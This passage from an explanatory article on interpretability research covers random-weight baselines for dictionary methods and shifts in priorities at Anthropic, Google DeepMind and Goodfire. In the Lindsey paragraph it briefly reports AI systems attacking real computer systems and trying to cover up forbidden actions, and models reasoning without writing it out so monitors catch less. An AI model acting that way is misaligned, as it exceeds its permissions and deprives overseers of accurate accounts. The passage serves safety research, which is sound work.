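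The scale of a control's random weights also matters, because it affects how activations grow from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues found that random weights redrawn at the trained model's scale behaved more like the trained model than Pythia's actual starting weights did. Some scores have no useful random baseline. For example, a random network predicts text so badly that it makes little sense to measure how well a dictionary preserves its predictions.

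None of the four controls tests whether the units are the network's real mechanism. The Boolean shortcut could beat all of them, because it imitates a network that has learned something and its features are far from random.

### How research teams have responded

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed cross-layer transcoders and MOLTs, has moved away from complete decomposition. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

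Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving easier. The need is also more urgent. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's monitoring already includes tools that read internal activity, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

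Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

These decisions are mostly judgments about what will be useful soon, and monitoring does not require a unique list of parts. The decisions do not show that complete decomposition is impossible.

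The interpretability company Goodfire is still trying to identify a network's actual parts. Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the weights partly to help developers tell which weights to edit and predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar kinds of text. Both are hard when developers cannot relate an explanation to particular weights. They acknowledge in a footnote that their approach assumes "ground truth" mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

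Cammarata would skip the decomposition and study neurons directly. Cammarata blames the muddled neurons in InceptionV1, an early image network, on its architecture and on weak tools. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that later improvements in architecture raise the share to 99–100% with the same model size and training data. Researchers could then use large numbers of AI agents to test explanations on the network itself, without first choosing among dictionaries.
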